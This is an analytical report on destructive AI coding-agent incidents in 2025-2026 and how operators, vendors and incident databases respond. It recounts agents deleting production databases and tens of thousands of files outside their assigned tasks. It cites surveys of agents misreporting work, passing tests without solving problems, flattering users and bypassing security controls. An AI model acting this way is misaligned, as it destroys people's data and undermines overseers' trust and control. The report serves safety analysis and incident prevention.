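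The first quality drop lasted from August to early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults in the infrastructure that served Claude: it sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code in some answers, and picked lower-quality responses too often. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, welcomed the detailed explanation but wrote that Anthropic's reputation for serving its models reliably had "taken a notable hit". Users who blamed the model were wrong about the cause, but they could still have solved their problem by moving to another developer, because Anthropic both made the model and ran the faulty infrastructure.

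The second case concerned Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes to the product:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
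- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its messages short. One test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. People who used the same models directly through the API were unaffected, which is good evidence that the models still worked normally.

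An operator who noticed the decline in late March could have responded in several ways.

| Response | Effect on the two faults then present |
|---|---|
| Switch from Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | None, because both faults affected both models |
| Raise the reasoning effort in Claude Code | Fixes the first fault but not the memory bug |
| Use Opus 4.6 through the API in an unaffected harness | Avoids both |
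| Move to a rival's model and tool | Avoids both, but may convince the operator that the model was at fault |

The cheapest switch would have done nothing, and the most drastic one would have worked for a reason the operator might never have discovered.

This explanation comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in protecting its models' reputation. But Anthropic also makes Claude Code, so it wasn't blaming another company. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, accepted that the models "were not to blame" based on Anthropic's account.

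Some users were angrier about how Anthropic had handled their complaints than about the faults. Fortune (2026) reports that they felt "gaslit" and that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. It also quotes a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD, who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic said that it never makes its models worse on purpose. This matters if software users resemble the bank customers, because they would then be more likely to leave over a fault that seemed deliberate.

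Public cancellations can't show how many people left, or how many would have left anyway. One user complained that Anthropic had admitted the problem on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Anyone who moved to OpenAI that week had two possible reasons, the problem with Anthropic and the new model.

### What surveys of AI suppliers measure

Investment firms have published most of the widely quoted figures on which models companies use. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, reported that by mid-2025 Anthropic had 32% of large companies' use of language models, ahead of OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%. OpenAI had held 50% at the end of 2023. These shares measure use in live products, not spending.

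A later survey by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, found that about 56% of companies' spending went to OpenAI and that 44% of companies used Anthropic's models in live products. Both sets of figures could be right, because a company can use one supplier heavily while paying another more, but each investor's headline measure ranks its own investment first.

Neither measure counts how many companies switched vendor. The shares Menlo reports would change if companies moved to Anthropic, but also if Anthropic's existing customers used it more or if new companies chose Anthropic as their first vendor. The shares can also stay the same while customers switch, if equal numbers leave and arrive.

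The a16z figures are evidence against a mass departure of large companies from Anthropic after the faults of August and September 2025. Its presence among such companies grew more from May 2025 than that of any other leading developer. It might have grown faster without the faults, though, and individual subscribers could have behaved differently. The survey was also too early to capture reactions to the Claude Code complaints of 2026.

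Many companies use more than one supplier. a16z cites data from the research firm Yipit on about 1,000 medium and large companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. Those shares add up to about 140%, so at least about 40% must have used both. After an incident, such a company can move its riskiest work to another model without cancelling anything, so customer counts would not change.

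The figures on why companies switch are older. Willison (2024) quotes Menlo's 2024 report, in which organisations moving to a new model most often cited security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and extra capabilities (41%). Companies could evidently give more than one reason, since the figures total 173%. Menlo also linked some of that year's switching to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the most capable model.

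"Security and safety" covers much more than damage by agents, and a company can be concerned about it without having suffered such damage. For example, a16z (2025) found that large companies often preferred open models because running them on their own machines helped with data security and compliance.

None of these figures separates companies that had suffered damage from those that hadn't, so they aren't evidence that incidents cause operators to switch. A vendor could test this by using its own records to compare customers whose agents had caused damage with similar customers whose agents hadn't, over the same weeks. Suppose 12% of the first group left within three months and 9% of the second. Price changes and rival releases would have affected both groups, so the incidents would explain only about 3 of the 12 percentage points.

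### What a change of model can prove

An operator who changes models after a deletion and has no more trouble may conclude that the old model was to blame. That conclusion is justified only if the rest of the deployment stayed the same. In the three-factor formula for lasting loss, a new model mainly lowers the chance of a destructive attempt. If the operator also narrows a credential and adds a backup, the other two chances fall as well, and the operator can't tell from the good results which change helped.

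Replit separated Lemkin's test and live databases, and it also changed the models behind its agent. In 2026, he said that Replit had replaced one model within a couple of weeks without his knowing. Even if his agents never delete live data again, he can't tell whether the model changes or the separate databases are the reason.

Changing the model while keeping everything else the same is hard. Anthropic says that each model behaves slightly differently and that it spends time adjusting Claude Code before each release. A new model may therefore do worse in a harness tuned for the old model than in one tuned for the new model. This also makes switching harder, because an operator who has spent months refining instructions for one model may have to rewrite some of them for the next.

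Serious damage is also rare, so a short period without any is weak evidence that the new model is safer. Suppose an agent deletes something important in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. If its replacement is no safer, the chance of no such deletion in the next 1,000 tasks is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. That chance falls below 5% only after roughly 3,000 tasks. Few operators would wait that long, and the vendor might update the harness in the meantime. A controlled replay with both models would give a quicker answer without risking live data.

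## How operators change permissions after a failure

Operators who keep the same agent after a failure can still change its instructions, its access and how closely they monitor it. These changes are usually cheaper than switching vendors, and some limit the damage whichever model the agent uses.

### Five responses and the beliefs behind them

| Response | Belief about the cause that would justify it | Another reason to choose it |
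|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the instructions | The agent would have behaved well if told clearly | It takes minutes |
| Narrow the agent's access | The setup let a mistake do damage | It limits harm from any cause |
| Require approval | The agent can't judge this action, but a person can | A manager or customer wants a person to sign off |
| Check the results | The agent's reports are unreliable | Somebody has to review the work anyway |
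| Delegate less | The agent isn't good enough for the task | The operator has lost confidence in their own supervision |

The way an operator changes permissions after a failure doesn't prove what they blame for it. People fit better locks after a burglary without thinking the burglary was their fault. An operator who thinks the model is reckless can't retrain it, so they may narrow its access, just as an operator who blames the deployment would.

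Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents in which agents deleted remote code branches, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster and tried to change a production database. Anthropic attributes all of these to an overeager model, but the remedy it describes is an automated check in the harness.

### What users say they change

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal and colleagues asked users about their remedies for agents' failures. To choose which failures to ask about, they collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't expected. These contained 6,623 separate reports, which they sorted into 23 categories and seven groups.

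| Group | Typical complaint | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | The agent runs on without progress, or stops early | 29.0% |
| Adherence | It ignores an instruction or departs from the agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | It reports work it never did | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | It does more than asked, or takes a serious step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | It flatters the user or sounds too certain | 6.8% |
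| Exposure of information | It reveals private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | It passes a test without solving the problem | 1.9% |

These shares reflect what people choose to post about, so they don't show how often each failure happens. In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues therefore surveyed 73 experienced users, nearly half of them software engineers. Each participant read descriptions and short scenarios for five categories of failure, giving 365 evaluations. In 187 of these, the participant had experienced that kind of failure. In 114 they hadn't but found it plausible, and in 64 they thought it wouldn't happen in their work.

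The most common longer-term remedy that participants had used or would use was changing instructions, at 36%. They proposed permission changes in response to failures of autonomy, and checked the agent's output by hand in response to misrepresentation and deceptive optimisation. This pattern fits the beliefs in the first table, but the survey had no question about what had caused the failure.

After an agent overstepped its task, one participant threw away the agent's changes and redid the fix. From then on, they stated each task's limits more explicitly, used an automated check and reviewed every change before saving it. They didn't mention removing any of the agent's access. They rated the failure as slightly serious and were somewhat likely to delegate again.

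### Imagined failures and real ones

People who had experienced a failure proposed permission changes less often than people who had only imagined one, and relied more on instructions and manual checks. They also rated failures 0.60 points less serious on a five-point scale than people who only found them plausible, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues suggest that experienced users already know practical remedies. They also cite research in which people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience.

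Survivorship bias could produce the same pattern. The researchers recruited frequent users, who rated their own use of agents at 4.73 out of 5 on average. Anyone who had given up on agents after a serious failure would be missing from the sample, which would make failures look easier to tolerate than they are. Dietvorst's experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that some users would give up in this way.

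The survey also asked people with experience what they had done, and asked the others what they would do. Restricting an agent can mean more interruptions and blocked work, which people answering a hypothetical question don't have to deal with. Some of the scenarios were also alarming. In one, the agent wiped an entire production dataset. People recalling their own latest failure may have been thinking of something much milder.

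The groups also often judged different failures. Agreeing too readily, flattering the user and sounding overconfident made up 41 of the 187 evaluations based on experience but only 9 of the other 178. Removing a permission doesn't stop an agent from flattering users. Only 5 of the 17 people who judged the bypassing of security controls had experienced it. The difference in failures alone could make permission changes more common among imagined remedies. Mittal and colleagues accounted for the type of failure when they compared severity and willingness to delegate, but they report neither that adjustment nor any statistical test for the remedies. Only 14 to 17 people judged each category, which is too few to show which explanation is right.

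Evidence from more consequential failures suggests the opposite. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from public reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. People who described what they did next relied less on the agent to follow rules and more on mechanisms they could inspect. One added a program that checked every file change before it happened, and others turned off features whose effects they couldn't predict. Yan chose well-documented cases with real consequences, and 16 of the 30 people noticed the problem only after it had done damage. People may rewrite instructions after an annoyance but restrict the agent after a loss. Most of the reports end at the workaround, so they don't show how long the new habits lasted.

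### Why a missing permission is stronger than a written rule

The harness includes written instructions in the text the model works from. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the model treats their instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". A permission takes effect later, when the harness or an outside service decides whether to carry out the action the model chose. In the formula for lasting loss, an instruction lowers the chance that the model attempts a forbidden action, and a permission lowers the chance that the attempt runs.

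Written rules can fail even when the model isn't reckless. One person in Yan's study told Gemini CLI to delete only old notes and to show them first, but the agent deleted thousands of current notes. The instruction had no punctuation, and a commenter thought it could be misread. A Claude Code user kept safety rules in project subfolders, but the program loaded them only when the agent opened files with one tool. The agent used shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) instead, so the model never received the rules.

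Blocking a command in the harness is safer, but the block can be faulty or too narrow. Another Gemini CLI user had 14 active rules against dangerous commands, and the agent still deleted a branch twice because the program didn't apply them to shell commands. An agent may also reach the same result with a command that no rule covers.

A credential that can't delete data avoids both problems, because the service holding the data rejects the request however the agent phrases it. This protection fails if the agent finds a more powerful credential, as happened at PocketOS. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises operators whose agent can delete both data and backups to separate those powers before changing any prompts. They should then confirm that the service refuses the deletion.

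Operators can't replace every instruction with a built-in control. Yan's *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (2026) examined the instruction files that 481 public projects had written for Claude Code and found that only about 4% to 16% of the security rules matched a control built into the product. Claude Code can block the command that publishes a package, for example, but enforcing a rule against putting customer secrets in logs requires a person or program that can recognise a secret. Extra software can enforce some of the remaining rules. The developer gets no feedback on whether a rule is enforced, so an operator who adds "never delete production data" after an accident may think they have installed a safeguard.

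In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared a rules file with an enforced barrier, but the agents tried to cross the limits too rarely for the comparison to show whether the file helped.

Tight controls also cause problems. In three of the episodes Yan reconstructed, the software blocked actions that users had clearly authorised and gave them no way to proceed. Such blocks give operators a reason to loosen the controls again.

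### How people use approval prompts

Requiring approval looks like a compromise between trusting the agent and removing its access. How well it works depends on whether people ever refuse the agent's requests. Most published figures on this come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code.

| Measure | Figure | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97%, up from an earlier figure of 93% | August 2026 |
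| Proposed plans that users reject | 39% | August 2026 |
| Active command-line users with their own rule letting some shell commands run unprompted | 49.5% | August 2026 |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks bypassed | 25% | August 2026 |
| Sessions with full automatic approval, new users | about 20% | February 2026 |
| The same, users with 750 or more sessions | over 40% | February 2026 |
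| Turns that users interrupt, after about 10 sessions | 5% | February 2026 |
| The same, experienced users | about 9% | February 2026 |

Many of the users' own rules, such as one allowing any Python program, in practice let an agent run anything. The August figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The February figures come from an Anthropic study of agent autonomy. The Decoder reports the share for new users, and a summary by jc-aiwiki gives the rest.

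Experienced users apparently stop approving every step and instead interrupt when something looks wrong. Interrupting works only if they notice the problem in time. None of the reports Yan studied described anyone noticing a problem before the action began, and users fully contained the damage by intervening in only 6 of the 30 episodes.

More automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean more trust. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, that some users may have been setting up the product to suit them. People who disliked giving an agent so much freedom may also have stopped before their 750th session, which could raise the rate of automatic approval among those who remained.

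### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means paying less attention to permission prompts after seeing many of them. Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid software testers is better evidence of it than the approval rate. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

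If operators did no better than the testers, requiring approval would lower the chance that a destructive attempt runs by only about 14%. They might do better, because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had no data of their own to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing approval prompts with an automated check.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so fatigue may do less harm when a request is obviously dangerous. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of what users want, because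 it may reflect tiredness or a deadline.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt hadn't told the user what would happen. Many requests aren't obviously dangerous. A request to run a Python setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

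People also approve too much for reasons other than fatigue. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, and the prompts described them in plain language. Participants who had to approve or reject each action still allowed 40.3% of these seven.

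Participants in another group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. They saw fewer prompts than the first group, so fatigue is a poor explanation for their higher approval rate. They may have found some of the actions useful. For example, all 31 people asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved the call.

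### Whether "the user approved it" is a fair ground for blame

A click on "approve" shows that a person had a chance to prevent the damage, but not that they could have foreseen it, which also matters in the Path Model of Blame.

The case for blaming the user is strong if the approval prompt named the data and said that the deletion was permanent, and the user had time to read it. It is much weaker if the prompt was the eightieth that day and showed only the name of a script. The vendor designed the prompt and knows how rarely users refuse, so it can foresee that users will approve many dangerous commands. The vendor therefore shares responsibility even when the user was careless.

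Turning off prompts while the agent can reach production data is a better ground for blaming an operator than any single approval click, because it is a deliberate choice, probably made with time to think. Fatigue may explain why the operator wanted fewer interruptions, but they could have reduced them more safely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting commands run automatically inside a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

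The record of an approval can also be misleading. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, describes agents that worked through a developer's account. For one period, an agent session submitted every approval the account gave to colleagues' code. Seventy-one changes entered the main version of the software with no other approval, and no one could tell from the records whether the developer or the agent had decided to approve them.

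### Permissions before and after an incident

No published study appears to have compared operators' permissions before and after an agent caused damage. Indirect evidence suggests many corrections never change the permissions. At the startup, 35 of 45 corrections existed only as text, which a later session would have only if somebody gave it the file. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 58% of 6,145 agent configuration files had never changed after their first version and only about 0.5% declared any permissions. Many of those files were only months old, though, and operators can keep permissions elsewhere.

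Corrections made during a session may not last. Tang and colleagues found that after a coding session with at least one failure, the next session in the same project also had a failure 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without failures. Part of this gap would exist even if every correction worked, because some projects are harder than others.

Vendors' defaults are easier to trace. Railway and Replit made their defaults safer within weeks of a publicised deletion. Anthropic's largest recent change reduced human approvals. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In this mode, a separate model reviews risky actions and blocks those that look destructive or unauthorised.

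The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, it missed 17%, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

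Under the new default, if the automated check wrongly allows a deletion, the vendor can't blame a user for approving it, but it can still blame the operator who gave the agent a credential that could delete the data.

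## What lessons are drawn from incidents

A lesson from an accident is the belief that changing one thing, such as adding a backup or narrowing a permission, will make similar damage rarer or less serious. A sound lesson can still leave out most of what went wrong, because investigators drop causes as they work.

### From an event to a lesson

An investigator who wants to learn from an accident has to:

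1. establish what happened, in order, from logs and from the people involved;
2. work out which steps were but-for causes;
3. choose which of those causes to change, given the cost and who controls them;
4. check that the change works.

The second step usually produces several causes, as it did at PocketOS, and the third keeps only one or two. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990) that analysts tend to stop tracing causes when they reach one that looks familiar and has a known remedy. A programmer might stop at a missing backup, and a lawyer at a promise in the vendor's documentation. Analysts may also be tempted to stop when they find someone to blame. Amazon attributed the Kiro disruption to "user error", which doesn't explain why an engineer had such broad permissions.

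Hindsight bias makes the chosen cause look more obvious than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than others did, even when that outcome was false, and they were largely unaware of the effect. An investigator could reduce this bias by showing engineers the agent's log up to the last step before the damage, without saying what came next, and asking what they would do. If most of them would have let the agent continue, "the operator should have noticed" is a poor lesson to draw from the incident.

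Outcome bias leads people to judge a decision partly by how it turned out. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) described a physician who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision as better when the patient survived than when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both cases. With agents, this bias leads people to judge operators more harshly when a risk ends in damage than when the same risk does not. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and presumably very few of those end with a deleted database. The other operators take the same kind of risk as the few who lose data, but they have no incident to learn from.

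### Blameless postmortems

Software companies often review outages in a blameless postmortem, a written account that looks for causes without accusing anyone. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) popularised the practice. Reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. They record the timeline, the effects and the contributing causes, then assign follow-up work to named people. If an engineer approved a deletion that caused an outage, reviewers would write that the engineer thought the command covered only test data, rather than call the engineer careless, and would ask why nothing on the screen showed otherwise.

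The main argument for reviewing incidents without blame is that people hide mistakes when they expect punishment. The evidence is mostly indirect and comes from other fields. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied eight hospital units and found more recorded drug errors in units whose nurses rated their managers and working relationships more highly. She concluded that staff in those units were more willing to report errors. Her study supports the claim about reporting, but eight units are too few to show that openness leads to fewer accidents, let alone fewer software outages.

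Critics object that a review without blame can excuse negligence. A company can avoid this by handling discipline separately, so that people can still speak freely in the review. An operator who ignored repeated warnings about backups could then still face consequences. Similarly, American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation, but not for those who broke a rule deliberately.

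The objection to blameless reviews is stronger when the fault may lie in a product. These reviews developed inside companies, where one employer can order a repair regardless of who is at fault. A customer can't assign follow-up work to a vendor, and a vendor with a defective tool would benefit from a finding that nobody was to blame. Blameless reviews also protect people because those who fear being fired may conceal errors. That reason doesn't apply to a model, so reviewers can call its choice bad without losing information about the incident. The vendor's engineers may still need that protection from their own employer.

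### Grigorev's course platform

In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Alexey Grigorev explains how he lost the production database of his course platform in February 2026. Rootly sells incident management software, but the account is Grigorev's own. He teaches Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a state file listing everything it manages.

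He was setting up a second website from a new laptop and wanted it to share infrastructure with the course platform to save money. Claude Code advised him to keep the projects separate, but he overruled it. He had also forgotten that the state file was still on his old laptop, so Terraform found an empty state and began creating about a hundred resources when only five or six should have been needed. Because Claude Code was running without permission checks, the work had started before he could react.

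Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude to delete only the new resources, show him a list of them first and leave production alone. Meanwhile, he transferred an archive containing the old state file. Claude unpacked it into the working folder, so Terraform's state now described the live system. Claude then suggested deleting everything at once with `terraform destroy`, and Grigorev agreed, not knowing that the state had changed.

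AWS, which hosted the database, had deleted the nightly backups along with it. AWS had kept a hidden copy but took 24 hours to make it available. Grigorev could not report the problem until he bought a support plan that added about 10% to his bill.

He says Claude wasn't to blame, but also that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production file into that folder and then run the command. If so, the damage would not have happened without Claude's handling of the file. Users who blame themselves can stop investigating as early as those who blame the model. None of his changes requires anything from Anthropic, although Claude Code could, for example, always list what a `destroy` command would remove and wait for a person to confirm it.

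| Grigorev's change | What it reduces | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion protection in Terraform and AWS | The chance that an attempt to delete the database runs | An agent with enough access could switch it off |
| A nightly export, independent of the database and Terraform | The chance that a loss can't be undone | The outage, and any work since the last export |
| A separate Terraform project for the new website | The amount one command can destroy | The course platform's test and live versions aren't fully separate |

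An operator can make all three changes alone, but only AWS can change what it deletes by default. Changing that default would also protect customers who don't know about Grigorev's incident.

Grigorev thinks the main problem was that the agent could reach production at all, and that any serious project should make this impossible. He made other changes but not this one, because running separate accounts would be too much work for one person. He also suspects that he is still overconfident about Terraform. Operators can therefore learn something from an incident and reasonably decide not to act on it, so the changes they make don't show everything they learned.

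Other accounts leave out some of the causes. Fortune calls a small setup mistake on the new laptop "the root cause". The lesson from that, to copy the state file when changing computers, would have prevented this accident but very few others. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) blames "overreliance and insufficient safeguards", which covers more of the causes but doesn't specify which safeguard to add.

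### 48,000 files behind 614 links

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his live files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The post is no longer on Reddit, and nobody appears to have independently verified his story.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) gives the fullest account. A developer repairing software that analyses historical stock options told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repairs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test environment that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, in this case the live files.

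While clearing out an old test environment, a Claude Code agent treated junctions, which are links to other folders, as ordinary folders and deleted the contents of the folders they linked to. It deleted about 55,550 files when it should have deleted only about 7,300. According to Developpez.com's *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the fault was in a cleanup script the agent had written itself.

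Reddit users mostly blamed the developer for neglecting basic precautions and told him to use Git, the version-control tool. He was already using it, but the deletion also destroyed the stored contents of his local Git repository, which could still list thousands of file names but not restore the files. He had no copy on another machine, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* more precisely criticizes the lack of remote backups.

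| Lesson | What it reduces | Who can carry it out | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a copy elsewhere | The chance that a loss can't be undone | The operator | The faulty deletion, and work since the last copy |
| The tool should refuse to delete through links | The chance that an attempt runs | Anthropic, or whoever makes the deletion command | Deletions that go wrong in other ways |
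| Give the agent no power to change the originals | The chance that an attempt runs | The operator, more easily if the harness has a sandbox | Damage to the copies, and tasks that need the live files |

The advice to keep backups also applies after a disk failure or a stolen laptop, so it is useful to almost everyone but doesn't address what was wrong with the agent. If it is the only lesson drawn, the next customer with junctions and no remote copy will lose files in the same way. Onlookers can easily prefer this lesson because it requires nothing of the vendor and lets readers who have backups feel safe.

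"The tool should refuse" makes prevention the job of the party that can protect every customer at once. A safe deletion routine would follow any links in a path to find the real destination, and stop if that destination is outside an approved temporary folder. Claude Code's harness would have trouble enforcing this by reading commands, because a request to run a cleanup script doesn't show what the script will delete. The protection has to be in the deletion tool or in a sandbox that makes the originals read-only.

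A check for junctions would also prevent only some accidental deletions. Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, describes a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code accidentally created a folder named `~`. When it tried to delete the folder, the command line interpreted `~` as the user's home directory. The check wouldn't have helped because no junction was involved, but a sandbox without access to the home directory would have.

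Switching vendors might not help either. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent reports losing about 240 GB of data after redirecting several personal folders to another drive. The redirection may have caused a similar error by that agent, though the user's description doesn't establish this.

### A professor's lecture notes

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered the files through Dropbox and published the story in November 2026 to warn others.

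Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) adds that Baude had been at lunch. Claude admitted the deletion before he noticed it, and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox or wanted it to try. A prompt admission like this is useful regardless of what it reveals about the cause, because deleted files often become harder to recover over time.

Baude and the developer with the junctions both gave an agent a limited task and lost files outside it. Baude's files were also stored somewhere the agent couldn't permanently delete them. If he had kept them only on his computer, his decision to leave Claude working through lunch would probably look much more careless, even though it would have been the same decision.

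The deletion of a professor's law notes supports a lesson about backups but hardly any other. Cross (2026) points out in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that neither the model nor the program it used to access the files is public. The cause could have been a misread instruction, a faulty file tool or excessive permissions, and each would need a different fix.

### How incident databases record these cases

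Incident databases are meant to let people learn from others' accidents. Two of the best known are the OECD's monitor, which collects and classifies news stories automatically, and the AI Incident Database, whose human editors group reports under numbered incidents.

The OECD entry on PocketOS has fields for AI principles, industries, affected stakeholders, harm types, business function and the AI system's task, but none for the model, the harness, the permissions or the operator. The text names Claude Opus 4.6 and Cursor, but nobody could use the fields to list every incident involving either. The existing fields can also be wrong. For example, the entry lists real estate among the industries for PocketOS, which serves car-rental firms.

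Entries in the AI Incident Database use a standard sentence to identify who developed the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed, followed by a list of the systems involved.

| Incident | Listed as deployer | Model version in the list | Other items in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grigorev, February 2026 | Grigorev | None | Claude Code, Terraform, AWS |
| Replit, July 2025 | Replit | None | Replit's agent and platform |
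| A developer's 22 deleted tables, July 2026 | The developer | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code, Prisma, Supabase |

AI Incident Database editors do not use the word "deployer" in a fixed sense. They gave Grigorev that role because he had set the agent to work. Jason Lemkin had also set an agent to work, but in the entry on Replit they listed him only among those harmed, and listed Replit as both developer and deployer. Both choices are defensible, since Replit ran the whole platform. But anyone who counted deployers to find out how often operators lose their own data would include Grigorev and miss Lemkin.

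The AI Incident Database lists models, harnesses and infrastructure together without distinguishing them, and it labels Terraform an "implicated AI system" although Terraform is not an AI system. It also has no separate field for permissions. In the July 2026 case, the agent gave a database tool the address of the live database where the tool expected a disposable one, and the tool deleted all 22 tables. The incident summary mentions only in prose that the developer had granted the agent production access. Readers can therefore browse incidents by system, such as code assistants, or by deployer, but not by whether the agent held production credentials.

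### What a missing field makes impossible to learn

| Missing information | Question it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|
| Exact model at the moment of damage | Do newer versions still make this mistake? |
| Harness version and approval settings | Did a safeguard fail, or had someone turned it off? |
| Credentials and permissions | Would narrower access have stopped it? |
| Who chose each setting | Should the operator or the vendor make the change? |
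| Whether the data came back, and how | Which backups actually work? |

The model can change during a session. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Anthropic's harness had automatically switched the developer to Opus 4.8 before the deletion. Someone who recorded only the model he had selected would blame the wrong version. Recording even the correct model would be inadequate on its own because, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases*, the harness determines how Claude Code performs more than the model alone does.

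Entries can also be wrong about recovery. The OECD's text says Grigorev lost 2.5 years of data, and the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss". The entry on PocketOS reports significant data loss. All three operators got their data back. A researcher relying on these entries would conclude that such deletions are usually final and miss that Railway and AWS each held a copy the customer couldn't see. The AI Incident Database's summary does mention that AWS restored Grigorev's data.

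If an incident database recorded which safeguards were in place and whether the damage was lasting, it could answer some questions without counting the sessions in which nothing went wrong. In an invented example, a database holds 50 attempts by agents to delete live data. The provider delayed deletions in 25 of them, and 3 of those ended in lasting loss. There was no delay in the other 25, and 15 of those ended in lasting loss. The delay would appear to cut the chance that an attempt causes lasting loss from 60% to 12%. The comparison would still need care, because people seldom report attempts that a safeguard stopped, and operators who choose a cautious provider may be cautious in other ways.

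Vendors and operators hold most of the logs and tool details that investigators need, and news reports leave them out, so researchers currently have to fill the gaps by hand. Wang and colleagues had to recreate each incident from public reports before they could vary anything in it. The models they tested barely differed on one mistake, acting on the wrong target, and both Grigorev's deletion and the incident with the 48,000 files fit it. In those two cases, this is a reason to prefer lessons about access and backups over "use another model".

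*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, says that the company's researchers reviewed more than 7,200 public reports and verified 344 cases of damage to organisations between September 2023 and May 2026. No outside attacker was involved in 188 of them. Cyera sells products for controlling what AI agents can do with company data, so it benefits when the problem looks large, and it decided which cases qualified. Even if all 188 are genuine, the count can't show how risky agents are, because it also rises when more people use them or more victims go public.
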